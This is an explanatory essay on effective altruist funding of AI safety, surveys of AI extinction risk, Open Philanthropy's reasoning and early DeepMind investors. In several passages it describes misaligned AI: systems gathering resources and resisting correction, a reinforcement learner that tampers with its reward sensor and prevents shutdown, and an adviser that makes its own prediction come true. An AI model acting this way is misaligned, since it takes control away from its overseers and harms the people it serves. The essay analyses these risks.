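# Effective Altruist Money, AI Extinction Risk and the Race to Build AGI

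## What effective altruism, extinction risk and AGI mean

Since about 2015, donors in the effective altruism movement have funded work to prevent human extinction caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some of these donors, and people close to them, also financed, advised or founded companies trying to build AGI. Venture capital and technology firms later invested far more, so it is fair to ask whether people who feared AGI helped to speed up its development.

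In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head these companies, signed it along with hundreds of scientists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide halt, cites Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization. It also quotes Altman calling superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers,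 who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI might improve faster than anyone could understand or control it, though they did not mention extinction. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace that improvement.

### How effective altruists choose a cause

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. The name dates from 2011, and the philosophers Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill did much to shape the movement. Its members try to count everyone's well-being equally, wherever they live. Those who extend this to people not yet born, a view called longtermism, have a special reason to care about extinction, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing.

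The movement's funders compare causes by importance (how big the problem is), tractability (how solvable it is) and neglectedness (how little others work on it). In principle the three multiply:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage rise in spending) × (percentage rise in spending ÷ extra dollar)

The three factors are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. An extra $1 million raises spending by 10% in a field with $10 million a year, but by only 0.01% in a field with $10 billion. A small field can therefore be the better choice even where progress is harder to make. Nobody can measure the first two factors for extinction from AI, though, so the product of all three is only as reliable as the guesses used for those two.

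Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

### Extinction, AGI and AI safety

Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. Existential risk also includes catastrophes that people could survive. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent world dictatorship would count, and so might a world in which AI systems permanently made every important decision. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at one in six, with AI contributing one in ten. Writers often confuse existential catastrophe with extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the slang for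 a person's estimate of the chance of such a disaster, gives Ord's one in six as the probability of extinction.

AGI has no settled definition, but the term refers to what a machine can do. Open Philanthropy chose to plan around transformative AI, a term for AI judged by its effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Systems that could do the majority of the world's full-time jobs, at about the cost of human workers, would probably qualify. A system might also qualify without matching people at every task. It might speed up science enough just by reading papers, forming hypotheses and designing experiments, or it might make surveillance vastly cheaper.

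The idea that such machines could kill everyone reached the movement largely through Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Ord. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field of AI safety to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In its account, Bostrom argued that the possible outcomes are so extreme, good or bad, that research on control must come before the machines are built, and Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence built by current methods will escape control and end humanity. Loss of control would begin with a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference, so a system that plans well would tend to gather resources and resist correction. If it were also better than people at research, hacking and persuasion,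 they might be unable to stop it, and it could kill them by attacking them or by diverting the resources they need to survive. Extinction could also come from catastrophic misuse, in which the system obeys a person or government that has it design something like a pathogen that spreads before anyone can respond.

Capability work makes AI systems able to do more. Safety work is meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, and includes both policy and technical research. It also includes alignment, the effort to make a system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) separates the two kinds of research by purpose, counting as safety research any work whose main aim is to reduce risk, beyond whatever reduction comes from making systems more capable. A technique developed for safety may still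 improve a product.

Many researchers who worry about AI are not safety researchers in this sense. AI ethics deals with harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions, and some people in the field object that talk of extinction diverts money, talent and attention from those harms. Researchers in the two fields mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other.

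### How likely informed people think it is

The most complete evidence on AI researchers' views comes from a survey by Grace and colleagues. In autumn 2023, 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year answered it, 15% of those contacted. Most respondents got one of three versions of a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers concern existential risk more than extinction alone.

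From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict, brought together 169 people. Some were experts on particular threats, and the rest were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. They argued in teams and could win money for persuasive reasoning. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's later attempt with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The institute's most recent figures, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a survey in May and June 2026 and cover mass death short of extinction.

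| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues: 1,321 AI authors, 2023 | Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment, at any date | Median 5% |
| The same survey: 661 other authors | Human inability to control advanced AI causes it, at any date | Median 10% |
| The same survey: 655 other authors | Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | Median 5% |
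| The 2022 tournament: AI experts and superforecasters | AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | Medians 3% (experts) and 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*: 22 people | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% (concerned group) and 0.12% (sceptics) |
| Forecasting Research Institute: expert panel, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Medians 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid |

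The estimates vary partly because they refer to different events, and killing a tenth of humanity is much easier than killing everyone. Tournament forecasters who gave low figures stressed this difference, arguing that an AI at war with humanity would have little reason to hunt down isolated tribes and remote islanders.

The wording of a question also affects the answers more than it should. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in disaster, so it cannot be likelier than all of them together, yet the researchers asked the narrower question gave a median twice as high. Grace and colleagues found a similar inconsistency with dates. Their respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same odds for every occupation only by 2116. The most extreme case was in a public survey run alongside the tournament,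 where the median estimate fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when the organisers switched from percentages to odds and gave examples of rare events. People who work on AI have presumably thought about the matter more, and their answers may be steadier, but the difference between 3% and 5% still doesn't mean much.

Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records a median in the 40–60% range among people at a Harvard event on AI risk, before the discussion began. AI authors gave 5% on a similar question. People who attend such events are mostly worried already. The tournament had a milder form of the same problem, since about 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Refusals can also skew a sample.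 Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions that Grace and colleagues sent and declined to take part, arguing in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such wording promotes the idea of an existential threat. When a team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, they mainly named concerns other than existential threat, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

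But some of the disagreement would remain even with a perfect questionnaire. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) links it partly to knowledge. Many of the machine learning experts in that survey had encountered few of the central ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues likewise found higher estimates among people who had thought more about the risks. Neither survey can show whether studying the arguments makes people more worried or worried people are more likely to study them.

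Track records do not settle it either. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compared the tournament's forecasts with events on 38 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more badly. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by then. This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, since they expected much slower progress. But accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction, so the result does not vindicate the pessimists.

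Newer statements express more alarm, though they come mostly from individuals. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10% (McGreevy 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of alignment research, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In 2023, 35% of the respondents to Grace and colleagues said slower progress would make them most hopeful, and 38% said faster. The two surveys asked different questions, so this is weak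 evidence of a shift.

The choice between these numbers matters less to a philanthropist than it seems to, because even a 0.38% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of some 30 million lives, not counting future generations. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. These estimates don't show whether a given payment will lower the risk or raise it.

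### Grants, shares and public benefit corporations

A grant is a gift, so the donor gets no ownership or financial return, however valuable the recipient becomes. The donor can influence the recipient only through conditions on the money, a board seat the recipient agrees to give, or the recipient's hope of another grant.

An equity investment buys part of a company. Suppose one person gives $10 million to a nonprofit AI laboratory, while another spends $10 million on a tenth of an AI company. If the company becomes worth $10 billion, the investor's tenth is worth $1 billion, or somewhat less in practice, because each new issue of shares shrinks the earlier holders' portion. The donor has no stake to sell. The investor may also get votes, but some companies issue shares with few votes or none, so a large stake does not guarantee control. A stake gives even an investor worried about AI a financial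 reason to want the company to grow, and it can produce a fortune that the investor later gives to safety work.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, which its directors must weigh against the shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for failing to balance these interests. Directors can therefore give up profit for safety, but the public cannot force them to.

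Effective altruists try to judge a grant or investment by its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened because of it and what would have happened without it. Investing ten million dollars in a laboratory may change little except who owns the shares if a dozen venture funds also wanted them, but it may decide whether the laboratory exists if nobody else would finance it. Since nobody can observe what would have happened without the money, any claim that a donor or investor sped up AGI, or made it safer, rests partly on a guess about what other people would have funded.

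## How Open Philanthropy came to make AI risk a priority

Holden Karnofsky, who made the public case for Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, had spent years arguing against donations of this kind. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which recommends charities whose programmes are backed by strong evidence. GiveWell and Good Ventures later created Open Philanthropy. GiveWell's readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity that worked on the dangers Eliezer Yudkowsky described and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he still thought the institute was a poor choice for a donor.

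### The 2012 critique

Two years later Karnofsky explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with the institute's supporters. The institute expected an AGI to have a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and to act to get the highest score. A machine much cleverer than people could reshape the world to suit its formula, so the institute wanted to work out in advance a formula that matched human values. It called a machine with such a formula a Friendly AI.

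Karnofsky thought this plan was itself dangerous. He put the chance that switching on the machine would lead to disaster above 90%, even if the institute had a formal argument that its design was safe and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked that argument. The formula might leave out something people value, or the machine might have a mistaken picture of the world, and nobody would have found the error by experiment. He argued that complex plans usually fail when people have no chance to try something, see what happens and correct it.

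Karnofsky proposed "tool AI" as a safer approach. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. He argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so they could limit an AGI to giving advice. Such a system would have no aim of its own and so no reason to deceive anyone, and people could use it to study the safety of agents before building one. The institute seemed to assume that any AGI would be an agent. Karnofsky concluded that its work would probably not affect the risk of extinction, and that any effect would be to raise it.

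He had doubts about the organisation too. It had few impressive endorsements and few achievements that outsiders could check. In 2009, when its budget was $541,080, it had lost $118,803 to theft.

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the stakes made up for all this, since even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation. He called the argument a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. The term came from the institute's circle, and Yudkowsky also rejected arguments of this type. In the comments under his 2010 post, Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had confidence in the figures. He refused to pay when he knew only that the probability seemed very low and the donation looked good only because the possible benefit was so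 large.

### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, accepted much of the criticism of its past management. He thought some other objections were mistaken, but admitted that the institute had never answered them clearly in writing. Yudkowsky responded to the proposal for tool AI.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky argued that a tool sounds safe only until someone tries to specify it exactly. A useful adviser has to search a huge number of plans, predict their effects, choose one and explain it, and it can go wrong at each step. If it recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and a system scored on the accuracy of its predictions replies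 that the patient will soon die. The patient then commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. Designers of a safe adviser would therefore need much the same skills as designers of a safe agent, and the institute wanted to gather people who had them.

Yudkowsky also denied that software mostly gives advice. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs buy shares without anyone's approval. His point has held up well, although for some years chatbots seemed to support Karnofsky's view. A comment in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* judged both sides fairly wrong, because AI had become more general than the tool camp expected but hardly acted on its own. Developers have since turned the same kind of model into agents, which by 2026 could carry out long software tasks without a person approving each step. So even if an AGI could work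 purely as a tool, somebody would probably have a commercial reason to let it act on its own.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) gives most weight to the question of why so few experts shared the institute's fears. In 2012 he assumed that any important subject has experts, and that the experts on this one had a strong rebuttal but weren't bothering to engage. His best guess was that the rebuttal involved the distinction between tools and agents.

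Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues mostly had no interest in the subject or feared looking unserious, but they didn't necessarily have an argument against it. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as the institute, but more carefully. The book won praise from public figures, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky would have expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule the book. He found the published criticisms weak, and none of the AI researchers he read used his own argument about tools, which made him doubt that the argument mattered.

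In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then run by volunteers, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Open Philanthropy sent representatives, and their reports persuaded Karnofsky that the strong rebuttal he had been waiting for didn't exist. He didn't treat the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, because its wording was so broad. He now thought that no academic field had expertise in the question, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

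This was a good reason to drop his old objection, but weaker evidence that the danger was real. An argument may go unrefuted because few people have examined it. Open Philanthropy looked for opponents before it announced its decision. It asked to talk to 35 AI researchers, spoke with 25, and found fewer strong sceptics than it expected. But most of the researchers had spent little time on the question, and a few prominent people who Open Philanthropy thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, so the interviews probably understated the opposition.

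Karnofsky had other reasons as well. MIRI had improved its management, and he had come to respect the effective altruism community more, which made him more willing to trust its arguments. He had also learned about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. This method might make an agent easier to build than a tool, and people might find it very hard to see how either reached its decisions.

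### Musk's $10 million

Elon Musk attended the conference and soon afterwards gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as agreeing with leading researchers that AI safety was important. The institute then invited proposals for the first $6 million and had nearly 300 applicants.

Open Philanthropy saw this as the first attempt to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, and wanted it to go well. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later a co-founder of Anthropic, helped review the first round of applications. The reviewers concluded that good proposals would go unfunded, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. The combined money paid for 37 projects. Some researchers studied how machines could learn what people want by watching them, while others worked on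 autonomous weapons or the economic effects of AI. The money also funded a £1 million grant to research centres at Oxford and Cambridge (Oxford University, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015).

Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the extra projects would have received money from this competition without its grant. Musk had capped his contribution, and his terms required the institute to spend $2 million in each of three years, which made one- and two-year projects hard to fit in. But Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere. It cared as much about the applicants as about the projects, because academics who lost the first competition of this kind might not try the subject again.

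The gift also made Karnofsky worry that, if Musk and others had found the same arguments convincing, the cause might no longer be neglected by the time he wanted to fund it.

### The 2016 case for the cause

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky announced that the cause would be a major priority that year, and he made the case for it using the movement's three tests. Open Philanthropy mostly committed senior staff time, because few projects were ready to take large sums.

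On importance, Karnofsky was moderately confident that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%, and highly confident only that it was "at least 1%". He expected the results to be good on balance, but worried about two kinds of global catastrophe: misuse by authoritarians or terrorists, and accidents in which a powerful system pursued a badly specified goal. He thought such an accident unlikely overall, because people would take precautions. But he couldn't think of another technology that was as likely to transform the world so soon and had such a wide gap between its best and worst outcomes.

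Open Philanthropy considered AI risk neglected because many people worked on AI but very few worked on its dangers. In an earlier investigation, also titled *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its staff had found that MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on Musk's scale, and Musk was by now concentrating on OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Karnofsky acknowledged that well-funded AI laboratories might do all the useful safety work themselves.

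Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, in which case early research would probably be useless. He changed his mind partly because of the 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years, when methods in use in 2016 might still matter, and partly because researchers could describe problems they might work on immediately. One came from reinforcement learning, in which a system learning to play video games, for example, gets its reward from the score. A much more capable system acting in the real world might find that it could maximize its reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it, and then preventing people from switching the system off. This behaviour might never appear in tests, because the system would need to become very capable first. Karnofsky thought that even if research on such problems failed, it would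 train people who understood them.

He warned that "it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good". Alarming publicity could lead governments to regulate too early and turn AI researchers against the subject. Donors who pushed research that leading scientists thought pointless could discredit the field. He thought regulation in 2016 would probably be counterproductive, partly because it would slow down systems that did much good and posed little danger. He didn't list the risk that money and attention could help someone build AGI sooner, although Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI the following year.

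### What a donation might buy

Karnofsky thought in terms of expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, but he didn't calculate how many lives a grant might save. The calculation below shows what such an argument needs. Only the 10% comes from him, and the other figures are illustrative. Suppose that transformative AI, if it comes, has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and that $1 billion of safety work would remove one hundredth of that danger. Then:

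expected lives saved = chance of transformative AI × chance that it kills everyone × share of the danger removed × people alive

= 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 160,000

This comes to $6,250 a life. The first two factors give a 0.2% chance of extinction, about half what superforecasters estimated by 2100 in the 2022 tournament, so the result doesn't depend on an unusually gloomy view of AI.

It does depend on the third factor, the share of the danger that the money removes. Suppose the same donor could save a life for $5,000 through a well-tested health programme.

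| Share of the danger that $1 billion removes | Expected lives saved, counting people alive now | Cost per life | Compared with $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.6 million | $625 | Eight times cheaper |
| One hundredth | 160,000 | $6,250 | Slightly dearer |
| One thousandth | 16,000 | $62,500 | More than twelve times dearer |

If a donor can't tell these rows apart, the calculation can't show which cause is better. The money might also make things worse. Suppose the work has a 55% chance of removing one hundredth of the danger and a 45% chance of adding as much. The two mostly cancel, leaving 16,000 expected lives, the same as in the bottom row.

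Counting future generations makes the estimated benefit far larger. If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10 million billion of them. Removing one hundredth of the danger would then save 200 billion expected lives, at half a cent each. Even if the money did a million times less good, it would match the health programme. A donor who accepts these numbers hardly needs to know how well the work will go, as long as it is more likely to help than to harm. Karnofsky rejected similar reasoning in 2012. In 2010 he had already complained that most arguments for focusing on existential risk would sound equally good almost whatever the facts were.

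### Guesses that nobody can check

A health charity can compare deaths in places with and without its programme, but a donor to AI safety has no similar way to measure whether a donation helped prevent extinction. The donor might be wrong about its effect by a factor of ten, or might be doing harm, and never find out.

Karnofsky had made this objection himself, and answered in 2016 that philanthropists had often supported a field for many years before it produced anything. He also preferred work that would be useful in many different futures, so that less depended on any one forecast. Nick Beckstead, a reader who argued with him in the comments in 2010, had replied that people who can't name a probability can often be sure that it is above some minimum. For example, Beckstead couldn't say how likely the copper market was to do very well in 30 years' time, but he was confident the odds were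 at least one in a thousand.

Beckstead's reply is more convincing about the size of the danger than about a donation's effect on it. Karnofsky could defend a probability of at least 1% for transformative AI within 20 years, but he never gave a minimum for the share of the danger that a grant would remove. A comment in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* makes the point that the relevant probability is that of influencing the outcome, rather than that of doom. People who defend acting on small probabilities often compare donors to voters. Beckstead noted that someone in an American swing state may have about a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election, and that voting can still be worthwhile because the result affects so many people. But nobody has a rule for turning research grants into safer AI like the one that turns votes into an election result.

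### Disputes over the value of future people

Some people think we owe nothing to those who will exist only if we survive, because someone who is never born can't miss anything. They would not count the half-cent lives, but the 160,000 lives in the example are all those of people alive now. Beckstead similarly estimated in 2010 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives, without counting anyone not yet born. So a person can reject longtermism and still fund AI safety, but the case for doing so then depends heavily on which row of the table is right.

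Critics can also accept that future people matter but question how many there will be. Suppose that humanity faces a one in six chance of extinction every century, which is Toby Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe over roughly the next hundred years. If people survive this century, they can expect to survive only about five more on average. With 8 billion lives in each, the future adds 40 billion lives to the 8 billion at stake now, and the cost in the example falls from $6,250 to about $1,040 a life, still far above half a cent. Surviving the present gains humanity less if later centuries are dangerous too, so the enormous figures depend on the danger becoming very small. Some of their defenders expect AI itself to bring this about, because a well-aligned superintelligence could prevent other catastrophes. They may be right, but this adds another guess to the calculation.

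Karnofsky's case didn't depend on answering these questions. In 2010, he had written that he valued future generations but wasn't a strict utilitarian, someone who judges acts only by the total well-being they produce. In his 2016 post, he based his argument on how large a change AI might bring within 20 years.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics object less to the arithmetic than to how it draws attention away from other problems. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in Nature that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with the risks AI poses today. A House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That article also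 argues that wealthy people in the global North put extinction first while ignoring suffering that already exists elsewhere.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this charge in three online experiments. These were run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style the same across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

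The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't reliably reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first study, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence for distraction came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the third and largest study. Participants thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

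This is fairly strong evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people worry less about other problems. But critics are mainly concerned with newspapers, governments and funders, which have limited time and money, while a survey respondent can worry about several problems at once. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have never produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who talk about extinction may be failing to get the public's attention rather than diverting it from other problems.

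Open Philanthropy had to choose where its own money and staff would go, and in 2016 Karnofsky tentatively ranked job losses and rising inequality from AI below misuse and accidents. He expected job losses and inequality to develop gradually enough for people to respond, to do less extreme damage and to attract more attention from others. Critics can fairly say that he gave present-day harms lower priority. It is harder to show that work on those harms lost funding as a result, because Open Philanthropy might otherwise have spent more on its other causes, such as immigration policy.

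### Where effective altruists now rank AI risk

In the movement's own surveys, AI risk has risen steadily as a priority since 2015, when global health and poverty was clearly the top cause. In the 2019 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, AI risk came third, after global poverty and research into how to choose causes. By 2024 it was level with global health at the top. *EA Survey 2024*, by Pedersen and Moss, received about 1,850 responses to these questions. 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority, against 30% for global health and poverty, and about 70% put each at or near the top. Only AI risk and animal welfare had risen in the ratings since 2022.

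These respondents still supported other causes. On average they would give 37% of the movement's resources to helping people in the near term, 24% to helping animals and about 35% to longtermist causes, which included global catastrophic risks. Those who described themselves as highly engaged would give longtermist causes 38.9%, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged. One cluster of respondents agreed that the very long-term future matters most, and another disagreed.

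The surveys can't show whether Open Philanthropy led the effective altruism movement or followed it. Karnofsky said in 2016 that advisers and friends in the movement might be reinforcing his views, and a large funder's choices presumably influence what members think is worth working on. Respondents who rated AI risk highly were also more likely to reject the idea that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts. Karnofsky had relied on such experts in 2012, but changed his mind after deciding that there were none on this question.

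## DeepMind and the investors who feared what it might build

Before Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, a few people with the same worry had bought shares in DeepMind, a company that was trying to build AGI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in November 2010. Hassabis was a former chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, and Legg had helped popularise the term AGI. They wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, and they had nothing to sell in the meantime.

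### Peter Thiel's first investment

The founders reached their first large investor, Peter Thiel, through the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thiel, a Silicon Valley billionaire, paid for the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), which is based on 25 sources, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited, mainly in the hope of a minute with Thiel. Hassabis spoke there in August 2010. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to a Substack *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) also credits Yudkowsky with helping to make the connection.

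In December 2010 Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind. Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future* takes this figure from Mallaby, who says the price was low because "there was no other capital available". Hodson reports that Thiel put in roughly the same sum, £1.4 million of a £2 million round. Another early backer, David Gammon, agreed to invest only after Hassabis and Suleyman pitched the company to his wife and three sons, the youngest of whom was in middle school.

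At the 2009 summit, Thiel had said his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the explosion of machine intelligence that AGI might set off, would take too long to arrive, because he thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. Yudkowsky was already warning that AGI could be catastrophic, yet he helped DeepMind get money to build it from Thiel, who wanted it sooner.

### Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk

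Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, did share Yudkowsky's fears. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traces Tallinn's concern to his experience as a DeepMind investor, but Tallinn dates it to 2009, when he met Yudkowsky after reading his essays. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reports that he later invested more than $100 million in more than 100 startups, hoping to steer AI towards safety. He told Semafor, "I want to displace money that doesn't care". Tallinn says his fund did not invest in DeepMind's first round but joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Semafor also describes him as a board member.

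In a June 2014 CNBC interview, transcribed in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, Elon Musk said he had invested in DeepMind and another AI company, Vicarious, to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence", because he thought the outcome might be dangerous. He said he was not really looking for a return.

| Investor | When | Documented stake | Stated view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel, through Founders Fund | December 2010 | Nearly half, for $2.3 million | Feared that the Singularity would come too late |
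| Tallinn | Second and third rounds | About 1% by the end | Wanted to displace money that doesn't care |
| Musk | Before the 2014 sale | Small | Wanted to keep an eye on AI |

DeepMind soon needed far more money than these investors had given it. By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing more because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history. In 2013 Hassabis was trying to raise $65 million in the third round when Founders Fund backed out of a promised $10 million. Hassabis found a replacement at the last moment, and DeepMind nearly missed its payroll.

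### The sale to Google

The experience made Hassabis more interested in an approach from Google. Musk may have prompted that approach by boasting about his investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Page told Hassabis he could spend his career trying to build a company like Google, or join Google and use its resources to build AGI. Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself, and Facebook offered more money than Google. Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to realize that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly for its computing power. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $600 million by Hodson's account and $650 million by Mallaby's.

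Hassabis didn't want Google to have full control of what DeepMind might build. Hodson reports that in the year before the sale, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. If DeepMind created AGI, an Ethics Board would control the core technology, and Google could not take it over unilaterally. DeepMind never published the board's membership, but one of Hodson's sources said all three founders sat on it. Hassabis also wanted to limit how Google could use the technology. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026), Google recently agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons, although Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that this would not happen. Alex Turner tried to stop the agreement and resigned after failing.

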